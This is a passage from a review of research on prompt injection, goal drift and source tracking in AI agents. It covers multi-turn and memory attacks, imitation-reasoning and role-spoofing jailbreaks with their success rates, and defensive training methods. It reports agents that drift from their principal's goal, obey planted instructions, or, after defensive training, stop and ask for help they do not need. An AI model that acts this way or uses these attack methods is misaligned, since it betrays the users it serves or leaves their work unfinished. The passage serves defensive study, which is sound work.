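Four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) all drifted over 30 quarters when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Arike and colleagues then added a few lines beginning "Remember: your one and only goal is to maximize profits", or the equivalent for emissions. This greatly reduced drift for every model and both goals. A few dozen words in the right place largely offset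 30 quarters of contrary messages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the longer text has more influence.

Some of the original drift may also have been reasonable. The emails came from the fund's own stakeholders and employees and arrived in the user's turn, so an agent with a vague goal might sensibly conclude that these people had a say in that goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of unclear instructions than about the effect of text from strangers that is labeled as tool output.

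In a harder version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to pursuing low emissions and sell its most polluting holdings. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the agents did afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with profit phases of more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the polluting holdings.

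Length alone did not explain this. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift fell sharply, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and results with random strings, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They think the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

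### Continuing another agent's run

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025. Under the original pressure, with a clear system prompt and the goal of profit, GPT-4o mini still drifted, but all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift for 30 quarters.

They then had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and had a newer model take over for the next 10 with the whole record in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued GPT-4o mini's drift. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they act usually named the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

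The length of the inherited record also mattered. In the version with a temporary goal, GPT-4o mini completed a temporary phase of 16 or 32 quarters, then 10 more quarters, before handing over. After the shorter phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably returned to zero drift within 10 quarters, but after the longer one, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required the agent to put its entire budget, including existing holdings, towards the goal. One could also call it a failure to finish the task, since these models understood what they were supposed to do.

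An agent's record of its own actions could also influence it. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. In those two models, the agent's own record outweighed the shorter instruction.

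Models that ranked their instructions correctly were not reliably better at resisting drift. In a separate test, the goal was profit in the system prompt and low emissions in the next user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user message, although they had switched goals without difficulty in the previous test.

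The effect also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency department. The agent is told to put insured patients first, while messages and the deaths of sicker patients push it to do otherwise. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered after taking over a drifting run under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models may also have had different prior leanings in the two settings. Five runs per test, compared with ten in the trading simulation, are too few to settle this.

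An outsider cannot write the assistant's earlier turns directly, so these experiments go beyond the usual threat model. But the same situation can arise when one agent hands its context to another, or when an injection succeeds once and leaves a record of bad actions under the assistant tag. Even if a model ignored everything strangers wrote, that record would still be evidence about what it was supposed to be doing. In the terms of Wolf and colleagues, β might be close to zero for text under the tool tag but much larger for the agent's own past actions.

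### Attacks spread over many turns

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against attackers who work gradually. It has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five kinds of attack. In two of them the user is the attacker. In the other three, which are closer to Ines's situation, an outsider controls some of what the agent reads. The outsider may slowly shift the agent's objective, as when product pages lead a shopping agent to give more weight to a brand than to price. The outsider may also connect a harmful task to the user's task through plausible intermediate steps, or plant false entries in the agent's long-term memory.

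Jiang and colleagues compared the second of these attacks, task injection, with a single fixed message asking for the same harmful task. Spreading the attack over up to five turns raised its success rate from 62.5 to 79.9 per cent against GPT-4o and from 2.1 to 21.5 per cent against GPT-5.1. It made almost no difference against Gemini 3 (41.0 and 43.1 per cent), and Claude 4.5 resisted both versions every time. Only the gradual attack could respond to what the agent did, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading the attack over several turns.

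Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed and, separately, the number of steps in which the attacker could optimise its text. More turns raised the attack success rate steeply. Task injection against GPT-4o went from zero with no turns to about 80 per cent with five, and against Qwen-3 it levelled off at about 90 per cent after three. More optimisation steps brought smaller and slower gains, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the number of turns matters more. Extra turns add text, but they also let the attacker break a task into smaller pieces and place each one where it looks reasonable. The experiment did not put the same amount of text into a single turn, so it does not show that the volume of text caused the higher success rate.

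They also tested an obvious remedy for a short instruction, repeating it. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, with and without a copy of the user's prompt in every round.

| Model | Shifted objective | With prompt repeated | Injected task | With prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4 | 37.9 | 86.8 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.7 | 79.9 | 66.7 |
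| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 | 31.0 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.8 | 10.3 | 43.1 | 31.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the six models, repetition cut the success rate of shifted objectives from 56 to 33 per cent, but it cut the success rate of injected tasks only from 54 to 47 per cent. This is probably because a shifted objective contradicts the user's prompt, so a reminder makes the conflict easier to see. An injected task is presented as a step towards what the user asked for, and a reminder doesn't show otherwise.

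In a memory attack, the agent stores planted text as though it recorded the user's own preferences and retrieves it later. Claude 4.5 never carried out an injected task, but it failed in 38.8 per cent of the memory attack cases. By the time the agent retrieves the text, it no longer looks like something a stranger wrote, so a model that discounts text from strangers has no reason to discount it.

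Planted text can also stay effective over many interactions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) measured how often Qwen3.5-Plus used a false value planted by an attacker. When the value was in the current session, the rate fell from 62.7 per cent at the first later interaction to 40.7 per cent at the twentieth. The rate fell from 49.3 to 42.7 per cent when the value was in long-term memory, and from 68.5 to 63.1 per cent when it was in a saved skill (a procedure the agent keeps for reuse). Intervening text weakened the attack somewhat, mostly within a session, but most of its effect remained after twenty interactions.

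### Long but harmless text

Adding a lot of text can weaken a model's safeguards even when none of the added text is hostile. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded 80 harmful requests from a standard test with long, innocent passages on related subjects. The share of requests fulfilled rose from 23.7 to 58.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7 to 42.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23 to 29 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral 7B refused less often as the text grew longer, but it also became worse at carrying out the requests, so its rate fell from 58 to 54.5 per cent.

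Shah and colleagues found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant text had much less effect than related text. They suggest that the model spreads its attention over related text and so gives less to the harmful request, but they did not test this. The position of the request also made a large difference. If the relevance finding holds more widely, it matters for agents, because most of the material an agent collects is related to its task. However, the attacker in this experiment is the user, and the safeguard is refusal. An agent that refuses fewer harmful requests from its own user is not necessarily easier for a stranger to redirect.

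Longer context can raise refusal rates in some models and lower them in others. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5 per cent of harmful tasks to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 per cent and fell steeply, though the paper gives the final rate as about 10 per cent in one place and half the starting rate in another. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

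Much of this looks like a general decline in performance. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80 to 40 per cent and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, even though both models officially accept at least a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell by only 10 percentage points. Coherent text reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random tokens did, and a mixture of other task descriptions reduced it most. So related text may weaken a refusal more than random text does, while reducing task performance less.

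These models are older and often small, and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones. But the results show that an agent can lose its principal's goal without changing loyalty. It can fail Ines because it has lost track of a request it read 130,000 tokens ago, and an attacker who only wants it to fail could try to cause this with harmless text.

### Changing the hostile share directly

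None of the experiments above varies how much of the context an attack occupies while keeping the attack the same. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Voluntary Servitude*. They asked models to recommend a business, such as a surf school or a taxi driver, from a page of reviews and listings. Some reviews were fakes that warned of safety hazards at competitors and recommended the attacker's business. The attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time when the fakes made up 3.3 per cent of the page, and 78 per cent of the time when they made up 26.7 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.82).

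An eightfold increase in hostile text therefore made no detectable difference. This fits the mixture theory only if the smallest dose already had nearly the full effect. It fits equally well with a model that reacts to one alarming claim regardless of how many reviews repeat it. The fake reviews made factual claims, like the false suitcase review, so the result may not apply to commands.

The evidence on commands is thinner. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) placed instructions to leak private files in the setup guides of software projects and gave the guides to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attack counted as successful only if private data reached an outside server. Attacks still succeeded often when the injected text was a small part of the guide, and the text's position made little difference. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested hidden requests for a better score in scientific papers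 given to an AI reviewer. Repeating the request did not steadily increase its effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Position, which made little difference in the setup guides, mattered much more than repetition, and wording mattered most.

No experiment seems to have taken a fixed set of commands and increased their share of an agent's context from a small part to most of it. Zendel and colleagues stop at about a quarter of the page. It remains unknown whether an agent that resists one hostile email would also resist a mailbox in which nearly every message made the same demand. The effect of small shares is better understood, and honest text does little to dilute an attack. If one of the several dozen emails that Ines's assistant reads is hostile, the honest ones offer little protection.

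## Whether language models keep track of who wrote a text

Ines's assistant can discount a hostile email only if it can tell that Ines did not write it. Provenance is the record of who produced a text and how it reached the agent. A model that tracked provenance would internally represent the speaker based on the text's true channel, not on how the text sounds. It would represent a sentence on a hotel page as tool output even if the sentence read exactly like one of Ines's requests. The model still could not identify who wrote the sentence, but it would not mistake it for a request from Ines. Experiments published in 2026 found that models often make this mistake.

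### Perception and memorisation

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model could resist a web page that tells it to upload a file of passwords. With role perception, the model represents the command as tool output, which it should use as information and not obey. With attack memorisation, the model recognises a request for password files as a type of attack it saw in training.

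Perceiving who wrote a text and memorising known attacks produce the same score on a test made up of those attacks, but only perception should carry over to new ones. An attacker can reword a text without changing its source, but the new wording may no longer resemble anything the model memorised. Memorisation also makes the model less useful to its principal, because a model that is suspicious of every request to upload a file will be suspicious when Ines makes one.

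### Measuring separation from behaviour

Researchers first approached the question by comparing outputs. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d and an unrelated instruction x, and compare what happens when x is in the data with what happens when it is among the instructions:

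sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

Here g(s, x + d) is the probability distribution over the model's responses when x is in the data, and g(s + x, d) is the distribution when x is among the instructions. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and E averages over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero because it would receive the same text both times, while a model that never treated data as instructions should score high.

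Real models have too many possible responses to compute this score, so Zverev and colleagues also define a version that needs only the model's answers. In one example, the task is to classify the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and x asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has followed x. Among the cases in which the model follows x when it is in the instructions, the practical score is the share in which the model does not follow x when it is in the data. If a model follows 80 of 100 such requests when they are in the instructions, and 20 of those 80 when they are in the data, its score is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

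On 9,160 examples, models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13 and 73 per cent. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21 to 95 per cent. Further training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but these models then followed only 50 per cent of the extra instructions that appeared in the proper place, down from 68 per cent. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also somewhat overstate the problem, because the experiment put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, and developers had trained most of these models to follow both.

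A low score does not show why separation failed. The model may have mistaken the data for instructions, or it may have represented the source correctly and followed x anyway. A high score is also ambiguous, because it could come from memorised patterns.

### Role probes

To distinguish these explanations, Ye and colleagues examined the model's hidden states. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that turn weighted sums of these numbers into probabilities, to identify which of five role tags a token was under: system, user, assistant, tool, or reasoning. The reasoning tag marks the working that some models write before they answer.

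In ordinary conversations, text under the reasoning tag also sounds like reasoning, so a probe could learn to recognise the style instead of the tag. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues used 250 passages of web text for each model and placed every passage under each tag. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the hidden states. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which it had not been trained on.

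Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, advised a user on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent when they removed all the tags, and 85 per cent when they put the whole conversation under the user tag, as if a user had typed it all. In that last case, the probes gave the reasoning only a 2 per cent probability of being user text. The probes had learned only from tags, yet they responded to style even when the tag contradicted it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way, and they call the resulting errors role confusion.

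The case closest to Ines's is text that sounds like a user but arrives from a tool. Ye and colleagues tested this on four open models with 200 real conversations. The table gives the average probabilities, in per cent, for text that users wrote.

| Model | Read as user, under user tag | Read as user, under tool tag | Read as tool, under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
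| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

The tool tag did have some effect, but it lowered the probability of "user" by only 3 to 12 percentage points.

### Role confusion and attack success

Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that should work only if a model misjudges the source of a text. The attack adds a passage that imitates the model's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. They tested it on six OpenAI models (two from the gpt-oss family, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5) with 313 harmful requests. Under standard attacks, the models had complied with at most 4 per cent of such requests. With the imitation reasoning, they complied with about 60 per cent on average. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones.

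Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite the passages in ordinary prose while keeping the argument. Attack success fell from 61 to 10 per cent, with a drop for every model. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure reduced attack success to 26 per cent, and replacing one common two-word phrase reduced it to 42 per cent.

A further experiment tested whether the degree of confusion predicts whether an ordinary injection succeeds. Ye and colleagues took one command to send out a private file and framed it in 212 different ways, some of which presented it as coming from the user. They hid these versions in web pages and had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise the pages, 1,000 times in all. They measured how strongly the probe classified the command as user text in each attempt. The agent sent the file 2 per cent of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest readings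 and 70 per cent of the time in the group with the highest. The framing could have made the command more persuasive in some other way, so they also controlled for the role that each framing claimed. The odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high when the reading was 10 percentage points higher.

Role confusion does not fully explain whether injected commands succeed. User text under the tool tag scored 88 per cent "user" on the probes in gpt-oss-20b, yet in a separate test of 100 pages, plain injected commands succeeded only 26 per cent of the time against this model and at most 2 per cent of the time against the others. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to the models having memorised such attacks. Success rates rose to between 56 and 70 per cent when they added imitation reasoning, which supports their explanation. But the models might also hold a second record of the text's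 source that the probes do not detect.

### What a linear probe can show

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract some information from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses that information when it acts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested this difference on small open models. They wrote prompts in which the same command was either something to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. They trained a probe to tell the two roles apart on prompts in which quotation marks went with one role, then tested it on prompts in which the marks went with the other. The probe still scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

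They then changed the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B directly. They paired requests for the weather with requests for a sum, and copied one part of the hidden state from the first to the second, the part along the direction separating instructions from data. Copying it at layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose. Copying it at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82 to 98 per cent of pairs, while copying everything else changed it in 4 to 7 per cent. The distinction was therefore readable at earlier layers than those where changing it had much effect.

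These results do not contradict those of Ye and colleagues, because in the prompts of Yu and colleagues all the text came from the user, none of it imitated another source, and the surrounding sentence made clear what to do with the command. The two requests in each pair also came from the same person and differed in the tool they called for, so the experiment shows that late layers are sensitive to this direction but not that the model uses it to decide whom to obey.

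### False cues in newer models

Ye and colleagues probed only open models of up to 120 billion parameters. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested larger commercial models through their behaviour. Their attack injects text that imitates both the style of a user's message and the markers that separate messages. To isolate mistakes about the source, they compared it with a control in which the real user asked for the same harmful task. On AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8 per cent of the user's requests and 47.8 per cent of the injected ones. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6 and 29.7 per cent. Across six models, the injection was 63 to 104 per cent as effective as a real request.

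The attacker in this test had an advantage because the program around the agent passed on the injected text without altering any characters. With AgentDojo's standard formatting, which does alter some, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. With a different common format, it worked on both.

Edelman and colleagues also separated the two cues, style and markers, by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong when only the style was misleading but often wrong when only the markers were. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes about style. Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style therefore fits some models better than others.

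This matters for whether training can teach a model to perceive who wrote a text. Misleading style and false markers both completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B at first. Edelman and colleagues trained a separate copy to resist each, and each copy then did very well on unfamiliar examples of the kind it had trained on. But the copy trained on markers did not improve at all on style, and the copy trained on style improved only slightly on a few kinds of false marker. Each copy had learned to ignore one misleading cue without learning to use the true one.

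Modern language models have a reliable cue to who wrote a text, because each message starts with a special marker token that ordinary text cannot produce. If an outsider types the same characters, the software converts them into different tokens. A model could therefore find the latest real marker and read the role written after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do this without error using only two layers, for conversations up to any fixed length. The first layer identifies the role words that come straight after a marker, and the second selects the most recent of them.

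The construction includes a setting, η, for how much weight imitation markers receive. At η = 0 the model always identifies the true role of the preceding message, and at η = 1 it gives imitations as much weight as real markers. The two settings produce identical results in conversations without imitations, so training on those conversations does not favor the correct setting, η = 0. This would explain how very capable models can fail at such a simple task.

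The surrounding program always has a record of each message's true role, so it can compare that role with the one a probe reads from the model. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens, and these separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly. Asking the model who wrote each passage worked much less well, because an attacker could include an instruction about how to answer. But such a probe can detect only text that the model attributes to the wrong speaker. It would not catch the false suitcase review, which works even if the assistant correctly identifies it as a review.

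### The inseparability theorem

A model that always identified who wrote a text might still not act on that information. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no model of the usual design can be guaranteed to do so. Their theorem concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter a model. Most models give a token the same embedding no matter who wrote it.

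The property that Pant and colleagues want to guarantee is semantic-faithful control. Suppose that a model receives trusted instructions s and an untrusted text, which could be either u or u′. If u and u′ mean the same thing, the model should make the same control decisions:

u ≡ u′ implies C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

C is the probability distribution over decisions such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. The meaning of an email may affect these decisions, but its encoding may not, so adding a string of meaningless characters should change nothing. The argument against any guarantee has three steps:

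1. The model cannot always recover the source of a text. If trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of hidden states, to 1, when the two distributions do not overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time.
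2. Untrusted text enters the computation that produces control decisions, as it must in any useful agent.
3. There are unlimited ways to express the same meaning, and training covers a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control, so none can be guaranteed to prevent every prompt injection.

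The first step rests partly on an assumption. Embeddings certainly overlap, because "the" has the same embedding in an instruction and in an email. But later hidden states also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the hidden states for the two kinds of text were furthest apart at layer 8 and closer again at the last layer. However, two distributions can be close without overlapping. Edelman and colleagues' construction also shows that a model with shared embeddings can track roles perfectly if outsiders cannot forge its markers. Pant and colleagues treat markers as forgeable, which is true only of those made from ordinary tokens.

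The proof depends mostly on its third step, which shows only that good behaviour on a finite set of examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on all of them. Some models could still satisfy the property. For example, a model that refused every request and never called a tool or wrote to memory would satisfy it, though it would be useless. The proof also leaves open whether someone could establish the property for a particular model by analysing its weights.

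Semantic-faithful control also differs from resisting injection. An assistant that obeyed every hostile email, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the definition. But the third step applies to resistance even without the definition. A model that resisted every attack in its training may still obey one it was not trained on, so training and testing alone cannot guarantee perfect prevention.

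### Whether separate embeddings would help

Pant and colleagues' theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models that block untrusted text from reaching control decisions, or systems in which an outside program makes those decisions. It also does not cover models that permanently label text with its source, using labels that outsiders cannot write. Pant and colleagues give separate embeddings as an early example of such labels.

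*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that a word in an email has a different embedding from the same word in an instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could then distinguish instructions from data perfectly before the first layer, whereas in conventional versions it could do so reliably only after several layers. Averaged over six models, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent in one test and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent in another. The models had no training against attacks, so the new embeddings alone made them more resistant.

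The second and third steps of the theorem would lead us to expect those remaining attacks. Separate embeddings make the source available to the model from the start, but the data still enters the same computation, and nothing forces the model to act on the difference. Even a label that no outsider can forge therefore does not provide the guarantee that Pant and colleagues seek. Only a barrier between untrusted text and control decisions could provide it, and a complete barrier would also block influence that Ines wants, such as from the links she told her assistant to follow.

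## Training models to follow instructions according to their source

Training can make an agent much less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but it cannot completely stop that text from influencing the agent's decisions. Developers build examples in which an outsider's text conflicts with the principal's request, then adjust the model until it follows the principal. Models trained this way resist nearly all the fixed attacks in common benchmarks. They do worse against attackers who keep trying, and a tiny chance of failure on each email can add up to a large chance of at least one failure over a hundred emails.

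### Building the examples

Suppose a developer is training Ines's assistant. The developer takes a request to summarise some emails and inserts into one of them an instruction to forward her invoices. The assistant should write the summary and not forward the invoices, so the developer records that response as the target. A training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the target more likely given this mailbox. After training on thousands of varied conflicts between sources, the model should favour the higher-ranked source in conflicts that were not in its training data.

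OpenAI introduced this approach in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the builder's instructions above the user's and the user's above tool results. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), OpenAI's researchers trained models to follow lower-ranked requests that were compatible with higher-ranked instructions and to ignore requests that conflicted with them. Without the compatible requests in training, a model could learn to ignore its users altogether.

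Someone also has to decide which response is right in each example, which is slow when people do it and unreliable when models do. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* automates this decision for simple cases. It puts one instruction for processing a text, such as capitalizing it, in the system prompt and a different one, such as reversing its word order, in the user's message. A Python program for each instruction produces the matching response, so nobody has to judge which response obeys the system prompt.

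### From examples to weights

Developers use the examples in three main ways, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe for agents. StruQ, a defence from 2024, used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy recorded behaviour. StruQ, short for structured queries, marks instructions and data with separate reserved tokens. For an agent, the developer runs the original model in a clean context and records its actions, a₁ to a_T. The developer then inserts an injection and trains the model to take the same actions anyway, by minimising

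L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_t | H′_t)

H′_t is the context at step t, including the injection, and π_θ(a_t | H′_t) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded action. The sum is smallest when the model assigns every recorded action a probability of 1.

SecAlign, a later defence, uses preference optimisation. Each example has a response y⁺ that serves the user and a response y⁻ that obeys the injection. The standard version of the method minimises

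−log σ( λ [ ln(π_θ(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π_θ(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π₀ is the original model, λ is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap in square brackets grows. But the gap can grow even when the good response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the bad one falls by a larger factor. If training halves the probability of y⁺ and divides that of y⁻ by 100, the gap is ln 50, or about 3.9, and the loss falls.

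In reinforcement learning, the model acts for itself and receives a score. He and colleagues use the score

r = Φ_user × (1 − Φ_adv)

where Φ_user is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and Φ_adv is 1 if it did what the attacker wanted. The algorithm runs several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the average, measured in standard deviations. If two attempts out of eight score 1, the average is 0.25, so the good attempts receive about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the actions in the good attempts more likely. An agent that ignores the injection but stops before writing the summary scores zero, exactly like an agent that sends the invoices. The score therefore gives no direct information about which mistake to correct.

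### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's newer hierarchy training uses reinforcement learning. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems that a training set has to avoid. A model may fail an example because it cannot follow the instruction at all, not because it misjudged which instruction takes priority. People may disagree about the right answer to a subtle conflict. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever two instructions seem to conflict. IH-Challenge uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and it generates new hostile examples while the model trains.

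Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on it and tested the model on 16 benchmarks, some of them unlike the training tasks. The average score rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Unsafe behaviour in general safety tests fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, and the model reached the top of the scale on an internal test of fixed prompt injections against agents.

In OpenAI's table of results, the score on conflicts between system and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the score on conflicts between the system and the developer (the company that builds a product on the model) stayed at 0.86. The score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 in a test for needless refusals built from the same kind of tasks, so the model had not learned the refusal shortcut there. Its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but the share of conversations in which judges preferred it to an older model, o1, fell from 71 to 66 per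 cent, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions". The drops are small, but they suggest that the training made the model slightly less pleasant or useful to talk to.

### Agents that stop too soon

Training can also make an agent too cautious to finish its work. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks for a password change and tells the agent to complete it without further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and enters it, but a model with defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues attribute such failures to unbalanced training examples, which repeatedly penalise the model for following directions in tool results and seldom reward it for following useful ones.

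They also found that defensive training changed answers unrelated to tools. On 500 ordinary questions, they compared the original and trained models' next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With the same data and number of training steps, supervised fine-tuning produced 44 times as much divergence as their own method, RAISED, and preference optimisation produced 29 times as much.

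RAISED uses two copies of the same model, a frozen teacher and a student that learns. The teacher first writes a small simulated world, with working tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on legitimate guidance in a tool result. The teacher solves the task, and in a separate call it writes injections and chooses where to put them. The student then trains on both the clean and the injected versions by minimising

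L(θ) = E Σ D_KL(q_i ‖ p_θ(· | h′_i))

Here q_i is the teacher's distribution over the next token in the clean context, and p_θ(· | h′_i) is the student's distribution in whichever version of the context it sees. E averages over tasks, and the sum runs over every token that the teacher wrote. The student learns to act as though the injection were not there. It also learns the probability the teacher gave to each possible token. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, fine-tuning on a single recorded answer would push one of them towards 1, while RAISED aims to keep them at 0.6 and 0.4.

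Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, and with the filter PromptGuard 2. The table shows their results, in per cent, for Google's open model Gemma-4-12B.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks done, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks done under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks done, no attack | AgentDyn: tasks done under attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
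|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |

Both trained models resisted almost every attack, but SecAlign++ lowered the agent's ordinary performance by 16 percentage points on AgentDyn, whose tasks include helpful instructions from third parties. RAISED lowered it by less than 2 points. On Nemotron-3-Nano, RAISED was also more secure, with an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent on AgentDojo compared with 4.0 per cent for SecAlign++. RAISED still helped Qwen3.8-27B, which was already hard to attack, cutting its AgentDojo rate from 5.8 to 0.9 per cent.

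All these attacks were fixed in advance. The teacher writes its training injections without seeing the user's request, so few of them are likely to fit the task as closely as the restructuring email that worked against ChatGPT. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, so if the original model would have accepted the false suitcase review, the trained one probably will too.

### Marking the source of every token

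Some researchers change the model's input as well as its training examples. Role embeddings, also called segment embeddings, add a learned vector to each token's embedding to show which source it came from. ASIDE's rotation serves the same purpose and, as the previous section described, made models more resistant without any training against attacks. FocalLoRA, which *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* also lists, keeps the input as it is and retrains only the attention heads that respond to conflicts between instructions. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that control how much each earlier token affects the next one.)

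More attacks succeeded against ASIDE than against RAISED, though the models and tests were different. Training on conflicts teaches a model to act on a token's source, which marking tokens alone does not do, so developers could combine the two in one model.

### Training on more attacks

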